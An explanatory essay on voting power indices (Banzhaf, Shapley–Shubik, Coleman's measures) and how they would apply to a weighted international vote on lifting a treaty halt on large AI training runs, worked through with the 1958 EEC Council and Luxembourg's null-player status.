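# Voting power indices and weighted votes on lifting an AI halt

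## What it means to vote on lifting an AI halt

An AI halt is an international ban on training AI systems above an agreed scale, in force until the parties end or relax it. In training, a developer fits a model to data. Developers usually measure the scale of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps their chips perform. A halt's training limit is the amount of computation above which it forbids a training run. States that agree to a halt will also have to agree on how it ends, and one option is a vote in which some states' votes count for more than others'.

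In a weighted vote on lifting an AI halt, a state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. A state with a tenth of the votes may decide the result as often as a state with half of them, or may never decide it. Voting power indices, which scholars in several fields have developed since the 1940s, measure how often a member's vote would decide the result.

A halt needs a rule for ending it because most of its advocates attach it to a condition, and somebody has to judge whether the condition holds. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, would forbid training systems more powerful than the 2023 model GPT-4 unless their safety is certain, and accepts that it may never be certain. A fixed term avoids the judgement but ignores whatever the parties learn in the meantime. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, in an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still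 Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, described a stop of perhaps ten years, which governments would secure by ending the production of chips that can train frontier models. If a halt agreement has no clause on how it ends, the ordinary way to end it under the law of treaties is the consent of all its parties, so the default voting rule is unanimity.

### The position in early December 2026

No international halt on AI training is in force. Companies made the pauses that have taken place so far. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, urged developers to "pace the frontier", which meant slowing down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, as did Elon Musk, but none helped fill in the details. OpenAI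 paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced Amodei's account of the delay.

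The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (techtrenches.dev) objected that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates and that Anthropic alone decides when the work counts as ready. This description seems right, and it applies to any pause that one company imposes on itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed broader limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. These limits could loosen as confidence in safety measures grows, and he left it to "society" to decide how far. That answer will not work between states, because the parties to a halt will become confident at different times, and some will have reasons to claim confidence early.

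Governments have gone less far than the companies. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, Nautilus reported. But in September 2026 both governments announced an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both announcements. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this point, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though his position is not entirely settled. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites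 a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders want regulations.

Britain, which chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but do not include a halt. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that even this more modest deal needs the United States and China on board. Demands for an actual halt come from outside government and from individual legislators. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports one such demand, and US Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development. A vote on lifting a halt is therefore only a design question for now, since no existing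 body could hold one.

### Repeal, a higher limit, or an exemption

The parties could end a halt by repealing the ban, or by keeping it and raising the training limit. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP, the starting figure in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), and the largest run any developer can afford takes 10^27 FLOP. A vote to raise the limit a thousandfold would keep the treaty in force but allow every training run that developers can afford.

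Fixing the limit permanently to close off this route would be hard. Algorithms improve, so a dangerous system needs less computation each year, and Miotti therefore expected that the limit would have to be lowered over time. Some body must have the power to do this, and it can also raise the limit unless the text allows only reductions. The agency in Miotti's draft could adjust the limit, and could lift it on "compelling evidence" of safety. The articles on the agency and on the yearly conference of parties don't specify what majority either decision requires.

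Exemptions are the least conspicuous way to lift a halt. Under PauseAI's proposal, an agency would approve new training runs above a certain size, so particular developers could receive permission while the general ban stood. Even one permission can matter a great deal, because if the halt restricts only training, the developer of an approved frontier model can copy it and run it anywhere without asking again. An exemption also favours the state where the run takes place, whereas repeal frees every party at once.

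A different vote may govern each of these acts. International bodies commonly require different majorities for different decisions. In the World Bank's main lending arm, an ordinary decision requires a simple majority of the weighted votes, a capital increase requires 75%, and an amendment to the founding agreement requires 85%, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). (The survey is useful for its breadth, but it is a self-described rough note and draws heavily on conversations with language models.) If there are several ways to end or weaken a halt, the halt is only as durable as the easiest of them allows. Negotiators who spend all their effort on the majority for repeal, and leave exemptions to a technical committee, may leave an easier way around the halt.

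A state can also simply withdraw from the agreement. That takes no vote, but the possibility hangs over the choice of voting rule.

### Families of voting rule

Under unanimity, every member must agree. Under one state, one vote, a proposal needs a majority of members or a larger fraction, such as two thirds. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes based on some criterion. For a halt, this might be a state's compute share, meaning its fraction of the world's AI computing capacity. A separate-majorities rule divides members into groups and requires a majority in each. Forethought reproduced a table of 266 international organisations from the period after the Second World War, of which about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Unanimity was more common among small organisations and those concerned with security.

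The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes describe the choice of majority as a trade-off. In Forethought's summary, a larger required majority makes decisions harder to reach but means fewer states can be on the losing side. The trade-off takes an unusual form here because the status quo is a ban. Under unanimity, any single party could keep the halt going, including one that is behind in AI and gains from its rivals standing still. Under a simple majority of states, countries with hardly any advanced chips could keep the leading powers from training indefinitely. They could also vote to resume over the objections of a leading power that thought resuming was unsafe.

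Votes are usually weighted because states that can walk away will not join a body that can outvote them. PauseAI says of halts in general that no country will give up a competitive advantage for long if others keep theirs. In the negotiations over the satellite organisation Intelsat, the United States could have built a communications satellite system alone, but it traded away some control for the goodwill that came with an international one. Under the interim agreements, a substantive decision needed the US votes plus 12.5% from other members, which meant some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without any European state. Forethought tentatively reads the International Seabed Authority as the opposite case, in which members would not accept weighted voting and the United States stayed out.

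Weaker states object that a body with weighted votes can exploit them. Developing countries made this objection in the 1960s and 1970s, and they still complain that the World Bank under-represents them and lends on terms that suit its creditors. Forethought also lists lower compliance as a drawback of weighting, which would be serious for a halt because chips can move to whichever state enforces the ban least. In a development bank, votes follow financial contributions, so the members with the most money at stake have the most votes. But an AI catastrophe would not be confined to the states that own the chips, and a country with a negligible share of compute has as much to lose per inhabitant as any other. Forethought acknowledges that states may accept weighting only in lending institutions, or only where members make large financial contributions. If so, these precedents apply rather poorly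 to a halt.

One reply to the objection is to require separate majorities. In the Council of the Seabed Authority, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the members and a majority in each of several groups of states. Lifting a halt could similarly require a majority of the states with large computing capacity and a majority of the rest, so that neither group could lift it alone.

### Weights, quotas and decisive votes

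To compare rules it helps to write them in one form. A member's weight is the number or share of votes it casts, and the quota is the total weight needed to pass a proposal. The notation puts the quota first and the weights after it:

[51; 49, 49, 2]

In this example, three members, A, B and C, cast 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs a quota of 51 to pass. Each member votes yes or no. The quota is more than half of the total because otherwise a proposal and its opposite could both pass. A winning coalition is a set of members whose combined yes votes are enough to pass a proposal. A and B together have 98 votes, and A and C have 51, as do B and C, so any two members form a winning coalition but no member can pass a proposal alone.

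A member is decisive when changing its vote would change the result, given how the others vote. C has 2 votes, and the other two members can vote in four ways. If both vote yes, the proposal passes without C, and if both vote no, it fails whatever C does. If one votes yes and the other no, which can happen in two ways, the proposal has 49 votes and C's vote decides the result. C is therefore decisive in two of the four cases, and the same count gives two of four for A and for B. The rule has the same winning coalitions as [2; 1, 1, 1], a simple majority among three equal members, so the difference between 49 votes and 2 has no effect on any result.

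Small changes in the numbers produce very different bodies:

| Rule | Winning coalitions | Cases out of four in which A, B and C are decisive |
|---|---|---|
| [51; 49, 49, 2] | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 2, 2, 2 |
| [52; 49, 49, 2] | AB, ABC | 2, 2, 0 |
| [60; 50, 30, 20] | AB, AC, ABC | 3, 1, 1 |
| [51; 51, 47, 2] | A, AB, AC, ABC | 4, 0, 0 |

Raising the quota from 51 to 52 makes C a null player, a member whose vote can never change the result, even though C still has 2 votes. Luxembourg was in this position in the first council of the European Economic Community, from 1958. The same change gives A and B a veto each, meaning that either can block a proposal alone but cannot pass one alone. In [60; 50, 30, 20] only A has a veto, because B and C together have just 50 votes, but A still needs one of them to pass a proposal. In the last rule A is a dictator, a member whose vote alone settles the result.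 Moving two votes from B to A in the first rule is enough to produce this outcome, and B becomes a null player while still holding 47% of the votes.

Unanimity and one state, one vote can each be written as a single list of weights with a quota, but some rules that require separate majorities cannot. Suppose that A, B and C form one group, D, E and F form another, and a proposal needs two yes votes from each. The coalitions ABDE and ACDF win, while ABCD and ADEF lose because each has only one member from one of the groups. If a single list of weights described this rule, the two winning coalitions would have a combined weight of at least twice the quota, and the two losing ones would have less. This is impossible because both pairs contain A and D twice and everyone else once, so their combined weights are equal. The rule needs two lists of weights, each with its own quota.

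The notation also shows the danger of an easy exit. Suppose a treaty gives parties A, B and C 49, 49 and 2 votes respectively, and requires all 100 votes for repeal but only 51 to exempt a training run. C can veto repeal, and may have joined for that reason, but it can't veto exemptions, which A and B can grant each other as long as they agree. C has 2% of the votes in both cases, so its share doesn't reflect this difference. Working out who can end a halt therefore requires both the weights and the quota.

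## Luxembourg in 1958 and how decisive votes are counted

The best-known example of a member with votes but no influence comes from the European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the European Union. Six states founded it by a treaty they signed in Rome in 1957, and from 1958 they took decisions in a Council of Ministers, where each government had one representative. The *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* gave four votes each to France, Germany and Italy, two each to Belgium and the Netherlands, and one to Luxembourg. The quota was 12 of the 17 votes:

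[12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]

Under this rule, Luxembourg's vote could never change a result. Its weight still looked generous, because it had 5.9% of the votes and paid only 0.2% of the national contributions to the Community's general budget.

### A null player under one rule and not under another

A proposal needed 12 votes to pass and Luxembourg had one, so Luxembourg was decisive only if the other members' yes votes came to exactly 11. With fewer, the proposal failed even with Luxembourg's vote, and with more, it passed without it. The other five members held 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes. These numbers are all even, so no combination of them adds up to 11, and Luxembourg was therefore a null player.

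Luxembourg was also a null player under a second set of weights in the same treaty, even though these weights were not all even. For the part of the budget that paid for the European Social Fund, Germany and France had 32 votes each, Italy 20, Belgium 8, the Netherlands 7 and Luxembourg 1, with a quota of 67. Luxembourg's vote could therefore be decisive only if the yes votes of the others totaled exactly 66. Germany and France together have 64, and adding even the Netherlands, the smallest of the other three, brings the total to 71. If at most one of Germany and France votes yes, the highest possible total is 67, with Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands all voting yes, and the next highest is 60. The others can therefore never total 66. The drafters presumably did not notice that they had made Luxembourg a null player under both sets of weights.

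Luxembourg's lack of voting power would have been easy to miss. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had already pointed out that a member's vote might never be needed to form a winning coalition. But according to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025), the first academic proof that this was true of Luxembourg was probably by Steven Brams and Paul Affuso in 1976. By then the rule had been out of use for three years, because the 1973 enlargement brought new weights.

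The case is now a standard textbook example, but textbooks usually state it too broadly. Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, pointed out that the treaty had two rules for weighted votes. Twelve votes were enough where the treaty required a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive body. In all other cases the 12 votes had to come from at least four of the six members. For example, the Council could amend the employment conditions of Community staff on a Commission proposal, so 12 votes were enough. The treaty required no such proposal when the Council set the commissioners' own pay, so the four-member condition applied.

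Under the four-state rule, Luxembourg was decisive in one case, when France, Germany and Italy were the only other states voting yes. They had the required 12 votes but needed a fourth state. The rule affected no other coalition. A coalition without all three large states had at most eight votes from them, so it needed both Belgium and the Netherlands to reach 12, which gave it at least four members.

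The four-state rule combines two requirements, but unlike some rules of this kind it can be written as a single list of weights. Mayer gives it as

[10; 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1]

The three large states now have nine votes together, one short of the quota, and any small state can supply the missing vote. The *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission*, which merged the institutions of the three European Communities in the 1960s, reused the four-state version for certain votes under the older coal and steel treaty.

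Other provisions narrowed the null-player rule further. The Council could amend a Commission proposal only by unanimity, so Luxembourg could block any amendment even though it could not affect the vote on the unamended text. According to Mayer, every member also had a veto during a transition period that lasted until the end of 1965. In 1966 the members settled a French boycott of the Council with a compromise that gave each of them an informal veto where its vital national interests were at stake. If Mayer is right, the other members may rarely or never have been able to ignore Luxembourg on something it cared about a great deal.

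Mayer goes further and concludes that Luxembourg was not a null player at all, in part because it tended to take common positions with Belgium and the Netherlands. But this seems to be a separate question, because an alliance changes who is in effect voting, while the textbook claim is about the voting rule. That claim is correct for weighted votes on an unamended Commission proposal, but the textbooks are wrong to treat it as a fact about Luxembourg's place in the Community.

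### The Banzhaf measure and the Banzhaf index

Luxembourg's zero is easy to prove, but comparing the other members requires a count of the cases in which each is decisive. The Banzhaf measure is the probability that a member is decisive when every division of the others is equally likely. For a member i in a body of n members,

Banzhaf measure of i = d(i) / 2^(n−1)

where d(i) is the number of ways the others can vote that leave i decisive. The denominator is the number of ways they can vote in total, since each of the n−1 others can vote yes or no. In the Council it is 2^5, or 32. As Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, explains, treating all divisions as equally likely amounts to assuming that each member is as likely to vote yes as no, and that no member's vote is related to any other's. This is a strong assumption, and critics have attacked it.

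The Banzhaf index rescales the measure so that the values for all members sum to one:

Banzhaf index of i = d(i) / [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n)]

Take France first, under the rule that required only 12 votes. France has four votes, so it is decisive when the others have between 8 and 11. Leaving Luxembourg aside for a moment, five combinations fall in this range:

- Germany and Italy, with 8 votes
- Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, with 8
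- Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, with 8
- Germany, Italy and Belgium, with 10
- Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, with 10

Adding Luxembourg's vote to any of these gives 9 or 11, which is still in the range. Each combination therefore counts twice, once with Luxembourg and once without, so France is decisive in 10 of the 32 cases. Germany and Italy are also decisive in 10 cases each.

Belgium has two votes, so it is decisive when the others have 10 or 11. They have 10 when two of the three large states and the Netherlands vote yes, and 11 when Luxembourg does too. Each total can occur in three ways, so Belgium is decisive in 6 of the 32 cases, as is the Netherlands. The Banzhaf measure is 10/32, or 31.25%, for each large state and 6/32, or 18.75%, for Belgium and the Netherlands. The six members' decisive cases add up to 42, so the Banzhaf index is 10/42, or 23.8%, for each large state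 and 6/42, or 14.3%, for Belgium and the Netherlands.

The four-state rule changes these counts very little, because its only effect is that France, Germany and Italy no longer form a winning coalition on their own. Each of them therefore loses one decisive case. Each of the three small states gains one, because joining the three large states now turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The decisive cases become 9 for each large state, 7 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and 1 for Luxembourg.

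Where the treaty did not specify another rule, the default was a majority of the members, each with one vote. Under this rule, a member is decisive when exactly three of the other five vote yes, which can happen in 10 ways. Luxembourg was decisive as often under the default rule as France was in weighted votes on Commission proposals, though Mayer notes that most decisions required weighted votes.

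Being decisive differs from being on the winning side, and *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) counts both for the Council. If all 64 ways in which the six members can vote are equally likely, France gets the result it voted for in 42 of them, Belgium in 38 and Luxembourg in 32. Luxembourg is therefore on the winning side half of the time, although its vote never matters. The Banzhaf measure removes this luck, since it equals twice the probability of success minus one. For France that gives 2 × 42/64 − 1, which is 10/32 again. A party to a halt therefore can't show that it influences votes by pointing to how often they go its way.

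Felsenthal and Machover also express the measure in money. Suppose that someone will gain £1 million if the Council passes a proposal and lose £1 million if it does not, and knows the voting rule but nothing about the members' preferences. Control of one member's vote is then worth the Banzhaf measure times £1 million to this person. Under the rule that required only 12 votes, France's vote was worth £312,500, Belgium's £187,500 and Luxembourg's nothing.

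The index is less informative than the measure, because it compares members only under the same rule. Three equal members each have a Banzhaf index of 1/3 under both simple majority and unanimity. But each member's measure falls from 1/2 under simple majority to 1/4 under unanimity, because a member is then decisive only if both others vote yes. The EEC's two weighted rules happen to have the same total of 42 decisive cases, so the index can fairly be used to compare them. In general, a member's index can rise even when every member has lost influence.

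Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, proposed the measure in 1946, but most later writers on voting did not notice his work. His first paper used half the value used today, which makes no difference to comparisons. He also derived from the measure a rule for weighting countries by population. The American jurist John Banzhaf arrived at the same idea independently in a 1965 article, "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work". The rescaled version carries his name because he was interested only in the ratio of one voter's power to another's. The political scientist Douglas Rae and the sociologist James Coleman each reinvented parts of the idea within the next six years.

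### The Shapley–Shubik index

Between Penrose's paper and Banzhaf's, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a different measure. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) applied a technique from game theory to legislatures and committees, including the United States Congress. Suppose that the members of a body join a coalition one at a time until the coalition can pass a proposal. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings in which that member completes the winning coalition.

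As a formula,

Shapley–Shubik index of i = sum of s! × (n−s−1)! / n!

where the sum runs over every coalition of the other members that i turns from losing to winning, and s is the number of members in that coalition. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, the number of ways to put a group in order: 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6. The members who join before i can do so in s! orders and those who join after it in (n−s−1)! orders, out of n! orders for the whole body. Every ordering has exactly one member who completes a winning coalition, so the values sum to one without any rescaling.

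Under the Council rule that required only 12 votes, Luxembourg never completes a winning coalition, so leaving it out does not change the other members' values. The calculation then needs only 120 orderings of five members instead of 720 orderings of six.

Belgium completes a winning coalition when the members before it have exactly 10 votes. Those members must be the Netherlands and two of the three large states, which gives three possible groups. Each group can arrive in 3! = 6 orders, and the remaining large state comes last, so there are 18 such orderings. Belgium's index is 18/120, or 15%, and the Netherlands has the same index.

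France completes a winning coalition when it comes right after any of the five combinations listed above. Germany and Italy can come before France in two orders, and Belgium and the Netherlands can follow in two, which gives four orderings. Each of the other four combinations has three members and leaves one state to follow France, so each gives six orderings. France is therefore decisive in 4 + 24 = 28 of the 120 orderings, or 23.3%. As a check, 28 orderings for each of the three large states and 18 for each of the two small ones add up to 120.

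Under the four-state rule, Luxembourg is no longer a null player, so the count must include all 720 orderings. Luxembourg completes a winning coalition only when the three large states take the first three places and it takes the fourth. This happens in 3! × 2! = 12 of the 720 orderings, or 1.7%. The table shows both rules.

| | France, Germany, Italy (each) | Belgium, Netherlands (each) | Luxembourg |
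|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes, 12-vote rule | 23.5% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 12-vote rule: decisive cases out of 32 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 12-vote rule: Banzhaf index | 23.8% | 14.3% | 0 |
| 12-vote rule: Shapley–Shubik index | 23.3% | 15.0% | 0 |
| Four-state rule: decisive cases out of 32 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Four-state rule: Banzhaf index | 21.4% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| Four-state rule: Shapley–Shubik index | 21.7% | 16.7% | 1.7% |

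Under the 12-vote rule, most of the power Luxembourg lost went to Belgium and the Netherlands. On either index, the large states' power was close to their share of the votes. Belgium had half of France's votes but was decisive 60% as often.

### Why the two indices can part

In the Council the two indices differ by less than a percentage point, but the choice between them can still matter. Both start from the same list of coalitions in which a member is decisive, but they weight those coalitions differently. The Banzhaf measure counts every coalition equally, so in a body of six each one adds 1/32. In the Shapley–Shubik index all orderings of the members are equally likely, so all coalition sizes are too. The other five members can all vote yes in only one way, but exactly three of them can vote yes in ten ways, so each of those ten gets a tenth of the weight of the unanimous case.

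The next table applies this to France and Belgium under the 12-vote rule, with Luxembourg included.

| Others voting yes | Possible coalitions | Weight of each, Banzhaf measure | Weight of each, Shapley–Shubik | France decisive | Belgium decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/32 | 1/60 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/32 | 1/60 | 5 | 3 |
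| 4 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/30 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

Belgium does slightly better on the Shapley–Shubik index because four other members vote yes in half of its decisive cases, compared with four in ten of France's, and the index gives those cases more weight. The effect is small because every decisive case falls in the middle rows, where the weights differ only by a factor of two.

Weights can differ greatly in a large body. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) gives an example in which one member has 20% of the votes, many small members share the rest equally, and the quota is 50%. With 200 small members, each has 0.4% of the votes. The large member is decisive when between 75 and 124 small members vote yes, because their votes then come to at least 30% but less than 50% of the total.

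If every small member tosses a coin, the number of yes votes among them will fall between 75 and 124 more than 99.9% of the time, so the large member is decisive in nearly every division. A small member is decisive only when the others are exactly one small vote short of the quota, which happens about once in 10,000 divisions. After rescaling, the large member's Banzhaf index is about 98%.

The Shapley–Shubik index is based on a random ordering of the 201 members. The large member is equally likely to be in any of the 201 places, and it completes a winning coalition if between 75 and 124 small members come before it. That is true of 50 places, so its index is 50/201, or 24.9%. With the same votes and quota, the large member has nearly all of the power under the other index but only a little more than its share of the votes under this one.

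The gap widens as small members are added. Petróczy puts the large member's Banzhaf index at 47.7% with 50 small members and 74.4% with 100, and it approaches 100% as their number grows. The Shapley–Shubik index stays at about 25%. Its limit is w/(1−w), where w is the large member's share of the votes, which is exactly 25% when w is 20%.

Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether the small members' votes cancel out. If every member votes by an independent coin toss, the small members split almost evenly, and a member with a fifth of the votes can decide the outcome. The Shapley–Shubik value is the probability of being decisive if all members share the same chance of voting yes, and that chance is equally likely to be anything from zero to one. The small members would then often lean heavily one way, and the large member's vote would not matter. A halt with one very large holder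 of votes and nearly 200 small parties would resemble Petróczy's example. New evidence about whether AI training is safe would probably move many of the parties in the same direction, which is a reason to doubt the 98% figure. But their interests also differ, so the lower figure isn't obviously right either.

The two indices do at least rank members in the same order in any body with a single list of weights. A member with more votes can replace one with fewer in any winning coalition without making it lose, and Mayer notes that whenever members can be ranked in this way, both indices rank them alike. Rules with separate requirements may not allow such a ranking. Kovács and colleagues studied how enlargement would affect the present Council of the European Union, where a proposal normally needs 55% of the states and states with 65% of the population. They found a rare case in which the two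 indices rank members differently. If a halt treaty required separate majorities, the indices might therefore differ on which of two parties is stronger.

### Influence on the result, or a share of a prize

Writers also disagree about what voting power is. Felsenthal and Machover separate two ideas that earlier writers had often treated as one. The first is influence, the ability to affect whether a proposal passes, which the Banzhaf measure attempts to quantify. The second is power as a prize, the share a member can expect of a fixed gain that goes to the winning side. On this view, members bargain before the vote and make a binding agreement on how to divide the gain, and a member whose vote is needed more often can demand more.

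The Shapley–Shubik index is based on the second idea, power as a prize. It applies the Shapley value, a more general formula, to voting. Shapley published that formula in 1953 as an estimate of what each player can expect from a game in which players may form coalitions and share the proceeds. He derived it from a few conditions that he thought any reasonable division should meet, without modelling the bargaining itself. Felsenthal and Machover stress that the index does not depend on the story about members joining in random order, and that it is a mistake to reject it because real votes don't happen that way. They object instead that there is no satisfactory general theory of bargaining among more than two players, and they doubt that the idea of power as a prize can be made consistent.

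Napel considers the debates over which index is better mostly futile, and compares the indices to different maps of the same territory. His view is sensible when the indices give similar values, as they did in 1958. It helps less when one index puts a member at 98% and the other at 25%. In that case, which index is more relevant has to depend on the kind of decision being made.

Coleman argued in 1971 that in most votes the winners have no spoils to divide. The members are deciding whether the group will act, and the action has consequences for everyone. He allowed for exceptions, such as a party convention that nominates a candidate who can later reward supporters.

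A vote to repeal a halt fits Coleman's usual case, because repeal frees every party at once and those that voted for it cannot keep the benefit to themselves. The Banzhaf measure therefore seems the better starting point for repeal.

Exemptions are a less clear case. Each one favours a particular state, so a group of parties that grants them only to its own members comes much closer to dividing a prize. The analogy is still imperfect because the prize in the Shapley–Shubik model is fixed, while the parties could keep granting exemptions.

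A bargain over a prize requires members to vote as they promised, which nobody can check in a secret ballot. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that the prize idea does not apply to secret votes, while the influence idea applies to both secret and open votes. A secret ballot on exemptions would therefore make it harder for parties to trade permissions, but it would also hide each government's vote from its own citizens.

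### Computing larger councils

The possible coalitions of six members can be counted by hand, but each additional member doubles their number. With 27 members there are about 134 million, and with 191, the membership of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), there are about 3 × 10^57. Computer programs avoid listing them all by counting how many coalitions have each vote total.

One method uses polynomials. For each of the other members, write a factor of 1 plus x raised to the power of that member's weight, and multiply the factors together. Choosing the 1 from a factor stands for a no vote, and choosing the power of x stands for a yes vote. For Luxembourg in 1958, the other five members give

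(1 + x^4)(1 + x^4)(1 + x^4)(1 + x^2)(1 + x^2) = 1 + 2x^2 + 4x^4 + 6x^6 + 6x^8 + 6x^10 + 4x^12 + 2x^14 + x^16

The coefficient of each power of x is the number of coalitions with that many votes. For example, six coalitions have 10 votes and four have 12. Luxembourg would be decisive only if the others had 11 votes, which never happens because the result has no x^11 term. For a member with more votes, the program adds the coefficients for all the totals at which that member is decisive. The Shapley–Shubik index also depends on the size of each coalition, so the program uses a second variable to count members. The second variable also handles rules that depend on both votes and the number of states, such as the four-state rule.

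Finding the indices is hard in general, in the technical sense that nobody knows a method that stays fast for every possible set of weights, and most computer scientists think none exists. In practice the difficulty arises only when the weights are very large whole numbers, because the work grows with the quota. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, reduced the time for finding all members' Banzhaf values from roughly the number of members times the quota to little more than the quota itself. Their method for the Shapley–Shubik index takes longer by a factor of about the number of members. (They divide by 2^n and not by 2^(n−1), so their Banzhaf values are half of those given here. Differences of this kind are common, and it is worth checking the formula before comparing figures from different papers.)

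For a halt with nearly 200 parties and weights in tenths of a percent, the quota would be at most 1,000, and an ordinary computer could calculate both indices exactly. Petróczy did a larger calculation, finding the Banzhaf values of the IMF's 191 members at each quota from 50% to 87%. The program represented the voting rule as a decision diagram, a compact chart of yes and no votes that merges coalitions leading to the same result.

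When the rule is too complicated for exact methods, a program can draw coalitions at random and record how often each member is decisive. With 10,000 draws, the typical error is at most about half a percentage point, which is accurate enough for a large member but of little use for one of the small members in Petróczy's example. Such a member is decisive about once in 10,000 cases, so the sample could easily contain none of those cases, and the member would wrongly look like a null player.

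## Power to lift a halt and power to keep it

When France was decisive in the Council of 1958, its yes passed the proposal and its no defeated it. The Banzhaf measure counts the two together as one case, but in a vote on ending a halt they are different kinds of influence. A state that wants training to resume must be able to pass a proposal that would otherwise fail, while a state that wants the halt to continue must be able to defeat one that would otherwise pass. A voting rule can give a member much of one ability and very little of the other.

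### Coleman's three measures

Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, measured the two abilities separately and added a measure for the body as a whole. (Most later writers cite the version of 1971.) The power to act of a body is the share of all possible coalitions that are winning. If W of the coalitions in a body of n members are winning,

Power to act = W / 2^n

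A member's power to prevent is the share of winning coalitions that it could turn into losing ones by changing its vote. Its power to initiate is the share of losing coalitions that it could turn into winning ones. With d(i) again standing for member i's number of decisive cases,

Power to prevent of i = d(i) / W

Power to initiate of i = d(i) / (2^n − W)

The numerator is the same because each decisive case belongs to both counts. If France is decisive when Germany and Italy vote yes, then it could break the winning coalition of all three by voting no, and it could complete the losing coalition of Germany and Italy by voting yes.

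Under the 12-vote rule of 1958, 14 of the 64 possible coalitions were winning, so the Council's power to act was 14/64, or 21.9%. Eight of the winning coalitions contained all three large states, with any or none of the small ones. The other six contained two large states plus Belgium and the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg. France was decisive in 10 of the 14 winning coalitions, which made its power to prevent 10/14, or 71%. Its power to initiate, which divides the same 10 cases by the 50 losing coalitions, was 20%. Belgium's values were 43% and 12%. Luxembourg was a null player and had neither power.

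The Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of Coleman's two values, so it lies between them. For France it is 31.25%, as in the earlier count. All three values are equal when exactly half of all coalitions are winning, and they differ more as the power to act falls further below one half.

Comparing members' shares of each kind of power does not show the difference between the two. Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter (2014) point out in *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond* that rescaling either of Coleman's measures so that the members' values sum to one gives the Banzhaf index, because the denominators are the same for every member and cancel. France had 23.8% of both the power to prevent and the power to initiate, although it could stop most winning coalitions and turn only a fifth of losing ones into winning ones.

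### What happens if the vote fails

Which ability helps which side depends on the default, the outcome if no proposal passes. Blocking a vote preserves a halt that stands until a vote lifts it, but ends a halt that lapses on a set date unless a vote renews it. Of the proposals described earlier, Miotti's ban would stand until an agency lifted it, whereas the stop of perhaps ten years that Fithian and Holliday described would run out unless the parties agreed on something new.

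If two states must both agree to lift the halt, it ends in only one of the four possible divisions, when both want to lift it. Each state is decisive in one case, when the other wants to lift. Each therefore has a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/3. If both must instead agree to renew the halt, either can end it alone. Each state is still decisive in one case, when the other wants to keep the halt, but three of the four divisions now end it.

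| Rule | Divisions that end the halt | Power to prevent its end | Power to initiate its end | Banzhaf measure | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree to lift | 1 of 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both must agree to renew | 3 of 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A diplomat could describe either rule as requiring both states to agree, but one rule lets either state keep the halt against the other's will, while the other rule lets either state end it.

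The same reversal occurs in a body of any size. A winning coalition here is a group of states able to end the halt, whether the vote is on lifting it or renewing it. If the halt stands until lifted, a group wins when its votes reach the quota. If the halt lapses unless renewed, a group wins when the remaining states' votes fall short of the quota, because those states then cannot renew it. Mathematicians call the second rule the dual of the first. *The topology of simple games* (2025) states that the winning coalitions of the dual "are precisely the blocking coalitions" of the original.

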